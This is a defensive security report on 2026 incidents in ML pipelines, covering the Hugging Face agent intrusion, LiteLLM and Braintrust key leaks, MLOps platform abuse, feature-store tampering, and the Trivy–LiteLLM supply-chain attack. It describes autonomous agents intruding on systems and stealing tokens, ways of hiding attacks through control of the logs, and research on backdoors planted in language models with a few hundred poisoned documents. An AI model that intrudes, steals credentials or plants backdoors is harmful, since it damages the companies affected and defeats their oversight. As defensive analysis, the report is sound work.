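Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models, data sets or applications, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The only customer content the agent accessed was five data sets that appeared to relate to the challenges in OpenAI's test. The agent also read some operational records of search queries. These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, which included outside specialists. The agent seems to have used only a small part of the access it had, and a different intruder with the same credentials might have done much more.

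The company closed the two routes that had let the data set run code, rebuilt the affected nodes and rotated the credentials. It also tightened its admission controls, the type of check that had missed two settings at SAP.

### Credentials in logs and traces

At SAP, Wiz found the keys to the log storage in the log service's settings. Secrets can also end up in the logs themselves. AI gateways are especially prone to this because they handle requests that contain keys, and operators want detailed logs of those requests to track spending and diagnose faults.

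LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated 18 March, describes such a fault in its gateway, separate from the malicious releases later that month. LiteLLM lets operators add guardrails, which check the content of requests and responses. During a call, the gateway keeps the request's headers in memory, including the Authorization header, which can contain an API key. LiteLLM did not intend to log the headers, but it did log each guardrail's result. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request instead of a short verdict, LiteLLM logged the key in plain text.

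The keys could appear in spend logs, which record usage and costs, and in traces, which record the steps the software took to handle a request. Administrators with access to spend data could see the logs, and anyone with access to the monitoring system that stored the traces could see those. LiteLLM rated the fault as high severity and fixed it in version 1.82.3, but lists its duration as unknown. The fault did not let callers bypass authentication or change a model's behaviour. It mattered only where an operator had a guardrail of this kind and someone could read the resulting records.

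Many companies let a wide group of engineers read traces because it seems harmless. But in a permission graph, a trace containing a live key counts as a secret. LiteLLM advised operators to check which records they had kept, rotate any key that might have appeared in them and restrict access to logs and traces.

LiteLLM had leaked keys into logs before. According to a vulnerability record published by the security company Intruder, an earlier version masked only the first five characters of an API key, leaving almost all of it readable.

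Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating and monitoring AI applications, made a similar mistake in its software for tracing LiteLLM calls. If an application passed a provider's credentials directly in a call, the software could store them with the trace. It did not capture credentials that LiteLLM loaded only from environment variables. Braintrust's fix records only request fields that it knows to be safe. This is more reliable than removing fields known to hold secrets, because providers can use field names that the developer has never seen. Braintrust warns that its search for affected traces may miss some credentials for the same reason.

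Upgrading does not remove keys from traces a company has already stored. Someone who gains access to the trace store months later can still use any key the company has not replaced. A temporary credential would probably have expired by then, but many AI providers' keys last until someone revokes them.

Monitoring companies may also hold customers' keys deliberately. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that in May 2026 hackers accessed one of Braintrust's AWS accounts and compromised AI provider secrets stored with the company. Braintrust asked customers to rotate their keys. The break-in at their monitoring supplier had also exposed their accounts with model providers.

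### How control of the logs can hide an attack

An attacker who can change logs may be able to hide the rest of the attack. Khan and Stawinski did this on a small scale at PyTorch when they deleted the logs of their own jobs. Wiz reported access to SAP's log bucket but did not report changing anything in it. Log services need to write to their storage, and many also delete old entries to save space, so keys stolen from one may let an attacker erase the record of the training job that started the attack.

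A cluster administrator may not need those keys. Someone with the rights Wiz gained through Tiller could stop the log collector or configure it to ignore one container, so that no record would exist. They could also falsify a model endpoint's prediction logs, which could distort the monitoring job's results and any later training that used the logs.

While investigating the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agent's own logs from an outside machine that the agent was using as a base. The logs covered about 17,600 actions, which the company compared with its own platform's records. Most victims cannot expect to recover such a detailed record of an intruder's actions.

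Records also have to reach someone who can act on them. Hugging Face's automated analysis of security signals flagged the compromise, but the intruder had spent a weekend moving between clusters. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

A company can protect its records by copying them to a separate log account, where the cluster can add entries but not erase them. This would also help with deleted pipeline records, a problem in the LiteLLM compromise of October 2026. But if LiteLLM's logging fault or a similar one writes a key to those records, the company cannot easily erase it, so it has to replace the key and restrict who can read the log.

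## IBM's tests of machine-learning platforms: what one credential does to data, features and models

An attacker who finds a working key in a log can sign in as its owner without exploiting a software flaw. In two studies, IBM X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to attack their own systems, tested what an attacker with that access could do on platforms where data scientists keep training data, run training jobs and store finished models. One login often covers all of these, so whoever steals it can copy the data and models, and sometimes replace them.

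The stolen credentials in both studies came from users, not from CI/CD pipelines. The results apply to a pipeline only if its own identity has similar rights.

### What one login could list, copy and change

Hawkins and Thompson tested Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML for *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, released in full in January 2025. Each of their examples starts with ordinary credential theft, in which an attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login to Azure, finds a BigML key in a public code repository, or copies a Google access token from an engineer's workstation.

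An attacker with a stolen credential needs only the platform's normal functions to find and download the projects, data sets and models its owner can open. Hawkins and Thompson copied models from Azure and Vertex AI and a data set from BigML, and they describe poisoning training data with the same kind of access. BigML's keys have no expiry date, so a key forgotten in old code may still work years later.

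Copying alone can do serious harm, as it did in 2026 at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. An attacker could also use a stolen copy of the fraud model to test payments in private until they found ones that passed.

In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins added Amazon SageMaker and MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking training runs and storing models. The attacks come from the team's tests of clients' systems, so they worked in real companies, though that doesn't show how many companies are vulnerable. For each SageMaker attack, Hawkins lists the most limited of AWS's ready-made permission sets that allows it.

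| Rights of the stolen AWS credential | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Read SageMaker and S3, Amazon's file storage | List the registered models and download them |
| Read SageMaker, read and write S3 | Replace a model's files, and so run code on the endpoint that loads them |
| Full control of SageMaker | Run code with administrator rights on a data scientist's cloud machine |

Replacing a model did not require permission to change the model registry. The registry entry points to files in S3, so anyone who can write to those files can change the model without changing the entry. AWS's ready-made permission covers every S3 bucket in the account, but write access to the model bucket alone would probably be enough. A permission graph therefore needs an edge from that bucket to the endpoint, even if the registry's permissions look strict.

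Another of Hawkins's scenarios closely resembles a pipeline compromise. The attacker finds a token for the company's code repository on a shared drive and uses it to edit a training project. The training environment then automatically fetches the new code, a setup Hawkins describes as common, and runs it on a SageMaker machine. Environment variables on such machines often contain credentials for an MLflow server or a data lake. The stolen token needs no AWS permissions because the company's own automation copies the code into AWS.

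### When a pipeline can do as much as a data scientist

If a company gives its pipeline the same role as a data scientist, someone who steals the pipeline's credential can do what the IBM team did. The thief can do much less if the role only allows the pipeline to register new versions of one model.

Cloud providers' instructions sometimes lead teams to give a pipeline wider rights than a data scientist has. Azure's Data Scientist role allows almost everything inside a workspace except creating computing resources or changing the workspace itself. Microsoft's training exercise *Automate model training with GitHub Actions* gives the pipeline the broader Contributor role over the whole resource group that contains the workspace. A resource group can also hold storage, databases and other workspaces. Learners then save the pipeline's credential as a GitHub secret, the kind of secret that the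 PyTorch researchers obtained by starting a job of their own. A simple set-up makes sense for teaching, but a team that copies it into production will give its pipeline the same broad rights there.

Microsoft notes that even the read-only Reader role in an Azure workspace can be used to view the credentials for the workspace's data stores. A monitoring job with that role might look harmless in an audit but still be able to get credentials for the data lake.

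For one forecasting workflow, Google Cloud tells customers to give one pipeline identity permission to upload models and to edit tables in BigQuery, its data warehouse. The workflow needs the edit permission to create temporary tables, but an attacker with this identity might also be able to alter the data for the next training run. If a company doesn't choose an identity for its pipelines, Google Cloud runs them under a default service account. That account can automatically receive the Editor role, which allows changes to most services in a project. Google Cloud recommends turning off this automatic grant.

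### The missing detection rules

Hawkins and Thompson reported a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of the platforms they tested. They supplied some in their full study, and Hawkins later published searches to run on Azure and SageMaker logs. One SageMaker search looks for an identity that lists the models, looks up one model's details, and downloads and uploads files, all from the same network address within 24 hours. In Hawkins's test, it identified the compromised data scientist's account. MLflow's server needs extra logging options turned on before a company can rely on its records for similar searches.

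These searches will be less useful against a stolen pipeline identity. The fraud company's deploy role reads and replaces models every day, so the search would produce constant false alarms unless the company exempted that role. An attacker who has read the pipeline's configuration may also know where the models are without listing them. The company would do better to compare each role's activity with its task. The test role, for example, has no reason to open the model registry, so a single attempt would justify an alert.

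### A deployed model that could copy its neighbours

*ModeLeak* describes two flaws that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team found in Vertex AI, both of which Google has fixed. In each case, a narrow permission gave access to much more than its name suggested.

To exploit one flaw, the researchers needed only permission to create a custom training job. The job ran under a Google identity that could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's project and access all its BigQuery tables, so a pipeline that could only start training jobs might have reached the whole data lake.

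The other flaw let a deployed model read the files of every model deployed in the same project, including other teams' models. The researchers altered a model's container so that they could control it once it was running, and deployed it in a test project. Its identity had read-only access, and their attempts to create, change or delete anything in the cluster failed. But they were able to download the project's deployed models and their adapters, the extra weights a customer creates by fine-tuning a language model. Google's web console did not let customers export tuned language models, but the researchers could copy the adapters from the storage behind it.

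In Wiz's test of Hugging Face, one customer's model could have exposed other customers. In this test, the models all belonged to one project, so the damage would have depended on what the company kept in that project. Palo Alto Networks recommends separating development and testing from production, and letting very few people deploy models to a project that contains sensitive ones. If deployment is automated, that limit has to cover everyone who can make the pipeline deploy a model.

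### Who can write to a feature store

Write access to a feature store also lets an attacker influence a model. A false value in the online part at first affects only the customer it describes. A false value in the offline part may change other customers' scores after the next training run, even if the attacker never touched their records.

Feast, an open-source feature store, has separate rights to read and write its online and offline parts. A company sets these rights in a *Permission*, which it can apply to chosen features by name or tag. For example, a job that computes live features could be allowed to write only to the online part, and a monitoring job could have no write access.

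Feast enforces no permissions until a company configures a way to authorise users. Feast's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* says that the open default keeps older installations working. Even with authorisation turned on, any user can do anything to a resource that no permission covers, so new features may be unprotected if nobody updates the rules. A company could routinely run Feast's command for listing uncovered resources.

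Feast also checks permissions only when a request goes through one of its servers. It always grants requests between its own services, and it doesn't enforce permissions for programs that use it in local mode. A job that has the password for the underlying database can probably bypass these checks too.

Amazon SageMaker Feature Store uses AWS's permission system. According to AWS's *Security and access control*, a company can grant or deny the right to write records for each feature group, a set of related features. But the same right covers both the online and offline parts. According to AWS's *put-record*, a record with a newer date normally goes to both parts and an older one only to the offline part, though the caller can choose. A job that needs to correct old training records may therefore also be able to change live features.

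In September 2026 AWS made it possible to update a single feature in a SageMaker Feature Store record. Previously a job had to read the record, change one value and write the whole record back. AWS describes the change in *Amazon SageMaker Feature Store now supports individual feature updates* (2026) as a way for several pipelines to update the same record independently. Existing write permissions cover the new function automatically, so an identity that can write but not read can now change one value and leave the rest intact.

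The new function also lets a company limit a job's updates to named features. One of AWS's example rules blocks updates to a credit score but not writes that replace the whole record, so a role with the ordinary write permission could still overwrite the score. A stricter example allows only single-feature updates, and only to features on an approved list.

AWS stores the offline part as files in an S3 bucket in the customer's account, so someone with write access to the bucket can also change the data directly, without permissions on the feature store. *AmazonSageMakerFeatureStoreAccess*, a ready-made AWS policy for running the offline part, allows writing to any bucket with "sagemaker" in its name. If the customer also keeps model files in such a bucket, someone using a role with this policy could replace them, as in Hawkins's test.

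### A false feature and a valid signature

A much simplified version of the fraud model shows what one write can do. The numbers are invented. Suppose the model uses a single feature, *n*, the number of recent chargebacks on a card. A chargeback is a payment that the bank reversed after the customer disputed it. The model computes:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = −3 + 0.8n

The company holds any payment that scores above 0.5.

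| Stored chargebacks (n) | z | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 0.05 | Accepted |
| 1 | −2.2 | 0.10 | Accepted |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.35 | Accepted |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Held |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | Held |

A card with five chargebacks scores 0.73, so the company holds its next payment. If an attacker changes the stored chargeback count, *n*, from 5 to 0, the score falls to 0.05 and the payment goes through. The model file's signature is still valid because the attacker has not touched the file. Checking the signature would detect changes to the file since the company signed it, but not changes to the inputs.

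To detect the change, the company would have to compare the stored value with the original chargeback records. Checking for unusual values wouldn't help, because most cards have no chargebacks. The prediction log wouldn't look wrong either, since 0.05 is the correct score for a card with *n* = 0. Comparing the online and offline parts can reveal a change the attacker made only online, but not one made to both.

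An attacker could use the same permission to harm honest customers. Raising their counts from 0 to 5 would make the company hold their payments, again without any change to the model.

### How altered records reach later models

Correcting *n* in the online store fixes the card's next score, but the false value may already be in the prediction log, which the fraud company later trains on. Suppose the log should contain 100 payments from cards with five chargebacks, 73 of them fraudulent, but the attacker reset the count to zero before 40 of the fraudulent ones. The log would then contain 60 payments with five chargebacks, 33 of them fraudulent. A new model that matched this log would score such a card at 0.55 instead of 0.73, even if the company had corrected every value in the online store. The other 40 frauds would be logged under zero chargebacks, hard to notice among thousands of ordinary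 payments.

An attacker with write access to the data lake can alter records directly, without waiting for the log. Poisoning a language model may take surprisingly few altered records. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents taught a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen phrase.

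One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

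A company that checks only the overall statistics of its training data would be unlikely to notice such a small share. Anthropic suggests that the result is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting any documents into the training set. But an attacker who can write to a company's data lake can already do that.

Producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern the study found holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The figure of 250 cannot be applied to a fraud model trained on tables of payments. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

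Research in 2026 has given mixed answers to that last question:

- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a harmful behaviour could survive clean later training. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to the 4 billion parameters they tested, and ordinary tests of ability gave no sign of it. Most of their tests used far more poisoned text than 250 documents.
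- *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points the other way on size. The poison shifted which of two options a model preferred. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.
- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on preferred answers switched off a backdoor that an earlier stage of fine-tuning had planted.

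The experiments planted different behaviours at different stages, so their results don't directly contradict one another. But a company that discovers poisoned data can't safely assume that more training will remove the effect.

### Recovering the data and the models

To recover, a company has to find and restore the altered records, then replace the models trained on the false data. Apache Iceberg, an open format for very large tables, keeps earlier states of a table as snapshots, so investigators can compare the current data with the data from before the attack. The company can restore a clean snapshot, but that also discards genuine changes made since. Iceberg also allows changes to individual records, as AWS explains, so the company can instead correct only the false ones. AWS's *Offline store* recommends Iceberg for SageMaker's offline features, but customers have to choose it when they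 create a feature group because another format is the default.

SageMaker also adds the write time to each offline record, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Feature Store offline store data format*. If the company knows when an attacker controlled the feature role, it can search for everything written in that period. The event date is less reliable, because AWS's *UpdateRecord* lets a caller change a value and keep the record's existing date. An attacker who wrote files straight to the bucket could also have faked the write times, so investigators would need the storage service's access logs.

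Old versions may be gone before anyone discovers the attack. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Feature Store now supports SageMaker Python SDK V3* (2026) describes settings that let customers make snapshots expire, which saves storage but may remove the last clean copy. AWS also keeps Iceberg's metadata in the same bucket as the data, so a role that can delete files there could destroy both the table and the information needed to restore it. The company therefore needs a copy that its feature and training roles cannot change.

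The company needs to know which version of the data each model was trained on. Without that record, it has to distrust every model trained since the earliest possible date of the attack. The fastest repair is usually to redeploy the last model from before that date, even if it is somewhat stale. The company can then restore the lake, recompute the online features from it and train a new model. It should pause automatic retraining in the meantime, or the pipeline may train another model on the altered records.

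## LiteLLM, March 2026: a security scanner that exposed release credentials

The IBM team started with credentials stolen from people, but in March 2026 attackers took LiteLLM's release credentials from its CI/CD pipeline. They apparently did so through Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks code and container images for known vulnerabilities. The attackers had altered Trivy to copy secrets from the machines it ran on. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages.

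Aqua had lost control of Trivy in much the same way, through a token stolen from its own pipeline. The attackers used Aqua's token to alter the scanner, the altered scanner to steal LiteLLM's token, and LiteLLM's token to alter the gateway. The attack therefore alternated between credential paths and artefact paths.

### Aqua's incomplete rotation

ARMO (2026) dates the first attack on Trivy to 27 and 28 February. An automated agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a job that used pull_request_target, the GitHub trigger that can expose secrets to an outsider's pull request. The agent stole a personal access token with wide permissions, and the attacker used it to delete all 178 of Trivy's releases. Aqua disclosed the attack on 1 March and rotated its credentials.

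Aqua took a few days to rotate the credentials and did not revoke all the old ones at once. An attacker with one working token could have used it to copy the new secrets, according to the Trivy team's account in the GitHub advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026).

Suppose an attacker holds two of a project's secrets, A and B, and each can be used to read the other. On Monday the project replaces A, but the attacker uses B to read the new A. On Tuesday the project replaces B, and the attacker uses the new A to read the new B. The attacker still has both working secrets. To prevent this, the project has to revoke both before it stores any replacement, even if its releases stop for a while.

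According to the advisory, this could have happened at Aqua, but nobody has established that it did. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which some of the old credentials still worked. Microsoft (2026) also traces the March attack to access left over from the earlier incident.

Aqua then failed a second time to shut the attackers out. It removed the malicious releases of 19 March, but on 22 March the attackers published two more Trivy images on Docker Hub, a public store of container images. They used separate Docker Hub credentials, so closing the route through GitHub had not stopped them. They also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologised on the project's behalf and announced that a full reset had invalidated every earlier credential.

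It is unclear whether one group carried out both attacks. The malware of 19 March carried the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua finds the link plausible but warns that the label could be false. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) describes hackerbot-claw as part of TeamPCP's operation, while SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says TeamPCP did not steal the original token. If SOCRadar is right, the access changed hands within three weeks.

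### The altered scanner of 19 March

The attackers used Aqua's release automation to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also altered trivy-action and setup-trivy, two components that run or install Trivy in GitHub jobs. They changed the code behind existing version numbers, so users could get the altered code without upgrading.

This was possible because most pipelines refer to such components by tag. A tag is a readable label, such as 0.34.0, that points to one state of the code. Someone with enough access to the repository can point it to different code, and a pipeline that uses 0.34.0 will then run that code without having been edited. The attackers copied the authors and dates of the original commits to make the history look normal. Their code ran before the real scan, which then finished as usual.

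The attackers altered 76 of the 77 trivy-action tags, according to the Trivy team's advisory and the public vulnerability record, OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026). They also moved all seven setup-trivy tags, which makes 83 in total. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* gives 75 of 76 for trivy-action. Aqua gives 76 of 77 in its timeline, but 75 in passages it took from another security company, Socket. The advisory's figure is better because the Trivy team could check its own repository.

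The attackers left only the 0.35.0 tag alone. According to the advisory, it was protected by a GitHub feature that locks releases, which the team had turned on shortly before publishing that version. Socket gives a different explanation, which Aqua reproduces: the tag already pointed to the code the attackers were using as their base. Aqua also warns that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, so the badge is poor evidence that a release is genuine.

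The table shows when each malicious item was available. The Trivy rows use the advisory's times, and the last row uses PyPI's figures, which are explained below.

| Malicious item | Available in March 2026 (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19th, 18:22 to about 21:42 | About 3 hours |
| setup-trivy, 7 tags | 19th, about 17:43 to 21:44 | About 4 hours |
| trivy-action, 76 tags | 19th, about 17:43, to 20th, about 05:40 | About 12 hours |
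| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22nd, 15:43, to 23rd, about 01:40 | About 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24th, 10:39 to about 13:11 | About 2½ hours |

Aqua says its team identified and contained the attack by about 20:38 on the 19th, but the altered trivy-action tags stayed up for another nine hours. A company checking its exposure should use the longer periods. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) treats anyone who pulled the affected image tags between 19 and 23 March as possibly exposed.

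Pinning trivy-action to the full hash of a safe commit protected many users, because moving a tag did not change which commit their pipelines ran. The exception was versions of trivy-action from before 9 April 2025, which fetched setup-trivy by tag, so a pipeline pinned to one of them could still install a malicious setup-trivy. A company that pins a component also has to check what that component downloads.

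Aqua reports no sign that its commercial products were affected. It builds them outside GitHub, with separate pipelines and secrets, and reviews new Trivy code before including it.

### From the scanner to LiteLLM's secrets

LiteLLM tested, scanned and released its software on CircleCI, a hosted CI/CD service. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives three reasons why a bad scanner there could lead to a bad release. Each reason corresponds to an edge in the permission graph.

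| Cause | Edge it created | Kind of path |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline did not pin Trivy | Aqua's release system → LiteLLM's scanning job | Artefact |
| All CI steps shared one environment | Scanning job → release secrets | Credential |
| Release secrets were long-lived and kept in environment variables | Release secrets → package and image stores, from any machine | Credential |

LiteLLM's scanning job installed whichever version of Trivy was newest, so anyone who controlled Aqua's release system could run code in LiteLLM's pipeline. If LiteLLM had pinned the previous version, 0.69.3, by its hash, the job would have kept running a clean scanner.

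It is still uncertain how the malicious scanner reached LiteLLM's pipeline. Boost Security sampled logs of the scanning job from 19 to 24 March, and every run in the sample had installed the clean version, 0.69.3. It also found that LiteLLM did not use trivy-action, which conflicts with Snyk's account that the altered action took the publishing token from a GitHub runner. But a LiteLLM maintainer, replying to dot_treo in *Tell HN*, a Hacker News thread, said the company had confirmed that a bad version of Trivy ran in its pipeline. Both findings could be true. The Trivy team says the malicious version, 0.69.4, was also distributed for about three hours through the type of Linux package that LiteLLM's job installed, and Boost may not have sampled a run from that period. LiteLLM's statement is the best evidence available, but no published log shows the theft.

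A scanner needs to read only code and images, but LiteLLM's scanning job could also read a password for publishing releases because every step had access to the same variables. Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets in that job. Judging by their names, they included keys for many model providers, credentials for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, database addresses, tokens for two secret stores, and keys for monitoring and alerting services. The names don't show which secrets were still valid or how much access each allowed. Even so, a job with these secrets could reach most kinds of system that an AI company depends on.

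A gateway has to work with many providers, so LiteLLM's tests needed keys for them, but the scanning job didn't need those keys. Trend Micro concludes that security tools in a pipeline have the same access as deployment tools. This was true at LiteLLM only because its steps shared an environment. In a separate job without secrets, the altered scanner could still have copied source code and falsified its own results, but it would have found no publishing token.

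The first two edges let the attackers read LiteLLM's release secrets while the scanner was running. The secrets were long-lived and did not expire with the job, so the attackers could use them later from another machine. LiteLLM says the attackers uploaded both malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing its release process, so the pipeline's tests and approvals could not stop them.

Aqua published advice for Trivy users on 20 March, four days before the malicious LiteLLM releases. If the theft had already happened by then, LiteLLM could have prevented the releases by replacing every secret the scanning job could read. Aqua says it has no central way to contact Trivy's users, and the maintainer didn't say in replies on Hacker News when LiteLLM learned of the compromise.

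PyPI's Trusted Publishing replaces stored tokens with short-lived job credentials, like those AWS issued in the 2025 break-in. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* claims that this would have prevented the attack, but that seems too strong. There would have been no permanent PyPI token to steal, but if the scanner had still shared an environment with the release step, malicious code might have requested a token and published during the run. A Hacker News commenter added the necessary safeguard of letting only the publishing job request the token. LiteLLM would also have had to move its releases off CircleCI, which PyPI does not list as a supported service for Trusted Publishing.

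Breaking any one of the three edges would probably have stopped this theft and upload, though the effect of short-lived secrets would have depended largely on how quickly the attackers acted. LiteLLM set out to fix all three, and put its tests, scans and releases in separate environments. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how an attacker still got a malicious release out of the new pipeline in October.

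The attackers also controlled a LiteLLM maintainer's GitHub account. Boost Security found records of the account closing a public warning about the malicious package at 12:49 UTC on 24 March. A few minutes later, the account made 70 private repositories public in just over three minutes. Several had names suggesting they held corporate customers' production set-ups. The scanning job's secrets included GitHub tokens, which may explain the takeover, but LiteLLM has not confirmed this. The PyTorch researchers had found personal tokens with similarly broad access in one maintenance job.

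### The malicious packages of 24 March

The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, which acts as a gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. The attackers could therefore steal secrets from a build job that only installed the package.

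A mistake in the added file exposed the attack. Each copy of the malware started another, until the machine ran out of memory. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) records how a company engineer investigated a frozen laptop and traced the problem to LiteLLM with the help of an AI coding assistant. A code editor plug-in had fetched LiteLLM as a dependency, without the engineer choosing to install it.

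Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's later analysis gives 46 minutes, and Snyk says about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads.

PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself and its timeline fits independent evidence. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which would be 11:58. At that time the FutureSearch engineer had just downloaded the malicious package from PyPI and was e-mailing its security team, so the package could not have been in quarantine since 11:25, the time given in FutureSearch's later analysis. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) also says the packages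 were up for at least two hours. The three-hour figure is therefore somewhat high, and the 40-minute figure is much too low. A company that checked its build logs for only the first 40 minutes after the upload could have missed most of the period. LiteLLM advised checking everything installed until 16:00, which is safely long enough.

The download counts also differ because they cover different time spans. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. One company's build jobs may download a package many times a day, so neither figure is the number of victims. PyPI's figure is about 780 downloads a minute. LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installs a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installs were not pinned and took the latest version.

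The altered scanner may have exposed more organisations than the LiteLLM packages did. SOCRadar, which sells threat intelligence, analysed records of 2,188 organisations in a collection of files attributed to the campaign, and 95% of them had appeared before 24 March. It stresses that these are signs of exposure rather than confirmed break-ins. Mercor and the European Commission were among the organisations breached in the wider campaign.

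### Why a gateway multiplies the loss

Suppose a company has 20 applications that all use the same five model providers. A gateway reduces the number of provider key copies the company has to store from as many as 100 to five, because each application then needs only a key for the gateway. Replacing a provider's key also takes one change instead of 20. But someone who takes over the gateway's host gets all five provider keys at once.

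A thief with these keys can run models at the company's expense. SOCRadar also lists exposure of prompts and other data as a possible result. That would depend on what the provider stores and what the key can access. Every application sends its prompts through the gateway, so malicious code inside it could in principle read or change them. However, the published analyses of the March malware describe it stealing credentials, not altering model outputs.

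The malware also searched for credentials unrelated to models. According to OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), it collected SSH keys, database settings and Kubernetes tokens, requested cloud credentials from metadata services, and tried to retrieve secrets from AWS's secret store. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that if the malware found a Kubernetes token, it tried to read the secrets of every application in the cluster and install itself on every node.

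Whether those attempts worked depended on the host's permissions. If the fraud company ran a gateway in the same cluster as its feature job and let the gateway's identity read all the cluster's secrets, malware in the gateway could take the feature job's credentials and then alter the feature store. The gateway can work without access to neighbouring applications' secrets or permission to start programs on other nodes. Removing those permissions would confine the loss mostly to the company's accounts with model providers, because the gateway still needs those keys.

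Provider keys are harder to contain because the gateway cannot work without them. A company can still limit the damage by setting spending caps, using separate gateways for testing and production, and keeping a list of keys so it can replace them all quickly.

### Why the official Docker image was safe

Customers who ran the official Docker image of LiteLLM's gateway, used its hosted service or installed it from the GitHub source code were unaffected. LiteLLM pins the official image's dependencies to fixed versions, and the image does not use the LiteLLM packages on PyPI that the attackers replaced. A company that built its own image on 24 March could still have included the malware if it installed LiteLLM without pinning a version.

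So LiteLLM had pinned the software it gave its customers but not the scanner in its own pipeline. Its customers were also lucky that the attackers didn't replace the official Docker image. Dholakia and Jaff say the shared environment held credentials for publishing Docker images as well as PyPI packages, so the attackers could probably have done so. The pinned dependencies inside the genuine image would not have protected customers from a replacement. Customers could have guarded against one by pinning the image to its content hash. LiteLLM compared its earlier published images with the source code and found them clean.

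FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed. A company installing one of those packages could have received the malware without knowing that it used LiteLLM. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every dependency, including indirect ones. PyPI says the lock file should also record their hashes.

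Snyk points out that hash verification would not have caught the malicious files, because the attackers published them with valid credentials and PyPI listed the correct hashes for them. This applies if a company fetched the newest version and checked it against PyPI's current list, but a hash recorded before the attack would have matched only the older, clean file.

Pinned software still has to be updated eventually, and the update may be malicious. PyPI therefore recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing any new version. That would have kept out both LiteLLM releases and Trivy 0.69.4. It might not have helped with the altered trivy-action tags, which had old version numbers and forged dates. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to combine it with vulnerability scanning and let urgent updates through early. The scanner itself needs to be pinned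 and to run in a job without release secrets.

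## Mercor and the European Commission, 2026: from stolen credentials to stored data

In March 2026, attackers used the altered copies of Trivy and LiteLLM to collect many secrets. They are known to have then stolen stored data from two organisations. After obtaining one AWS key, attackers stole data from the system behind many of the European Commission's public websites. Mercor, which recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI companies, has confirmed a theft but has not disclosed its size.

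### One AWS key at the European Commission

The best account comes from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, which helped with the investigation. The Commission was running a compromised version of the Trivy scanner that had arrived through normal software updates. On 19 March the attackers obtained an AWS key, apparently through Trivy. The altered components had appeared only that evening, so the attackers had the key within about six hours.

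On the same day, the attackers ran TruffleHog, a tool that searches for secrets and checks whether they work. They also used the stolen key to create a new access key for an existing user, which CERT-EU interprets as an attempt to avoid detection. They then explored the environment and copied data from it. On 24 March the Commission's security staff received alerts about possible misuse of Amazon's interfaces and an unusual volume of network traffic. The next day the Commission shut off the stolen key and the keys the attackers had created, which would still have given them access if only the stolen key had been revoked.

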